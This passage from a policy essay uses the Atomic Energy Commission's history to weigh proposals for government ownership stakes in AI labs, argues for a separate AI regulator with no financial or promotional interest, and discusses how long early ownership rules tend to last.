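Judge Madden's worry also applies to AI, since the government cannot learn much about a technical industry without talking to people who work in it. The problem may be worse for AI than it was for reactors, because the AEC had its own laboratories and reactor experts, whereas most people who have trained frontier models work for the companies. Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal to hire more public experts would help, even if the models those experts built never matched the private ones.

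The rule in Wenzell's case would not prevent the conflicts that a public stake creates, because an official who protects the value of the government's shares makes no personal profit. The AEC is a better guide to this problem. Mazuzan and Walker list its three main legal duties as developing and testing nuclear weapons, encouraging private industry to use atomic energy, and regulating safety. They say it tried to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry. When its safety advisers had doubts about Detroit Edison's breeder, the AEC kept their report from the state of Michigan. Marks wrote in 1955 that the AEC's secrecy and the law's vague wording left room for hidden subsidies, although he thought the agency had avoided them so far.

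The Cairo Review describes the government as already an evaluator and early user of the AI labs' models and the labs' partner in national security. Owning shares in the labs would also give it a financial interest in them. If a new safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or about $85 billion, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5 percent stake and about $43 billion on a 50 percent stake. Regulators might ignore such a loss, but other officials counting on the money would have a reason to object to the rule.

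But the AEC had this kind of conflict without owning shares in any utility. It wanted civilian nuclear power to succeed because Congress had told it to promote the industry and it had staked its reputation on the result. If the government turned down a public stake in AI, it would still promote the labs and buy from them while judging whether their models were safe.

Congress dealt with the problem by creating the NRC, a separate regulator. An AI regulator that held no shares, bought no models and had no duty to promote the industry would improve any of the ownership proposals, and it would be just as useful if the labs stayed entirely private.

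Erwin's argument against nationalizing AI is therefore more convincing as an argument against combining these jobs. Private utilities already owned most of the country's power reactors by the time the AEC lost the public's trust. Erwin also credits the NRC with letting the industry build most of today's plants, but utilities had ordered nearly all of them before the NRC existed.

### How long early rules last

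Marks ended his 1955 article by predicting that the new law might not settle the question of public versus private power. Congress later made many changes, including abolishing the AEC, but it kept the ban on commercial federal plants under the Atomic Energy Act, and private companies remained the main owners of reactors. These companies had long-lived plants and investors with property rights, and any large federal program needed both chambers of Congress to approve its funding.

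AI companies may lose their technical lead more easily, because models go out of date in months and chips in a few years. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a few years ago most people had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms.

The companies' ownership could become harder to change than their technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Schneier and Sanders. Once pension funds and ordinary savers own those shares, a law like Sanders's would halve their stakes as well as the founders'. Anyone who favors a compulsory public stake therefore has a reason to want it in place before the shares are sold.

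Government ownership can be temporary, since a fund can sell its shares and a government can return a company it has taken over. Gioino recalls that President Wilson put the country's telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in June 1918, and that the government gave them back in July 1919. The return was easier because the companies still existed and their equipment had changed little. If a government took over an AI lab for a year, many of the researchers might leave before it gave the company back.

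The requirement that both chambers agree protected private reactors in 1956 and 1961, and it now protects the labs against Sanders's bill and a very expensive public developer. It does less to stop the government from buying or negotiating for shares, because the administration has acquired its stakes in other companies without asking Congress to approve each deal. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization usually begins with measures like these, along with subsidies and dependence on government contracts. A later president could sell the shares or end the contracts just as quickly, whereas changing the ownership rules of the 1954 Act would have taken a vote of both chambers.
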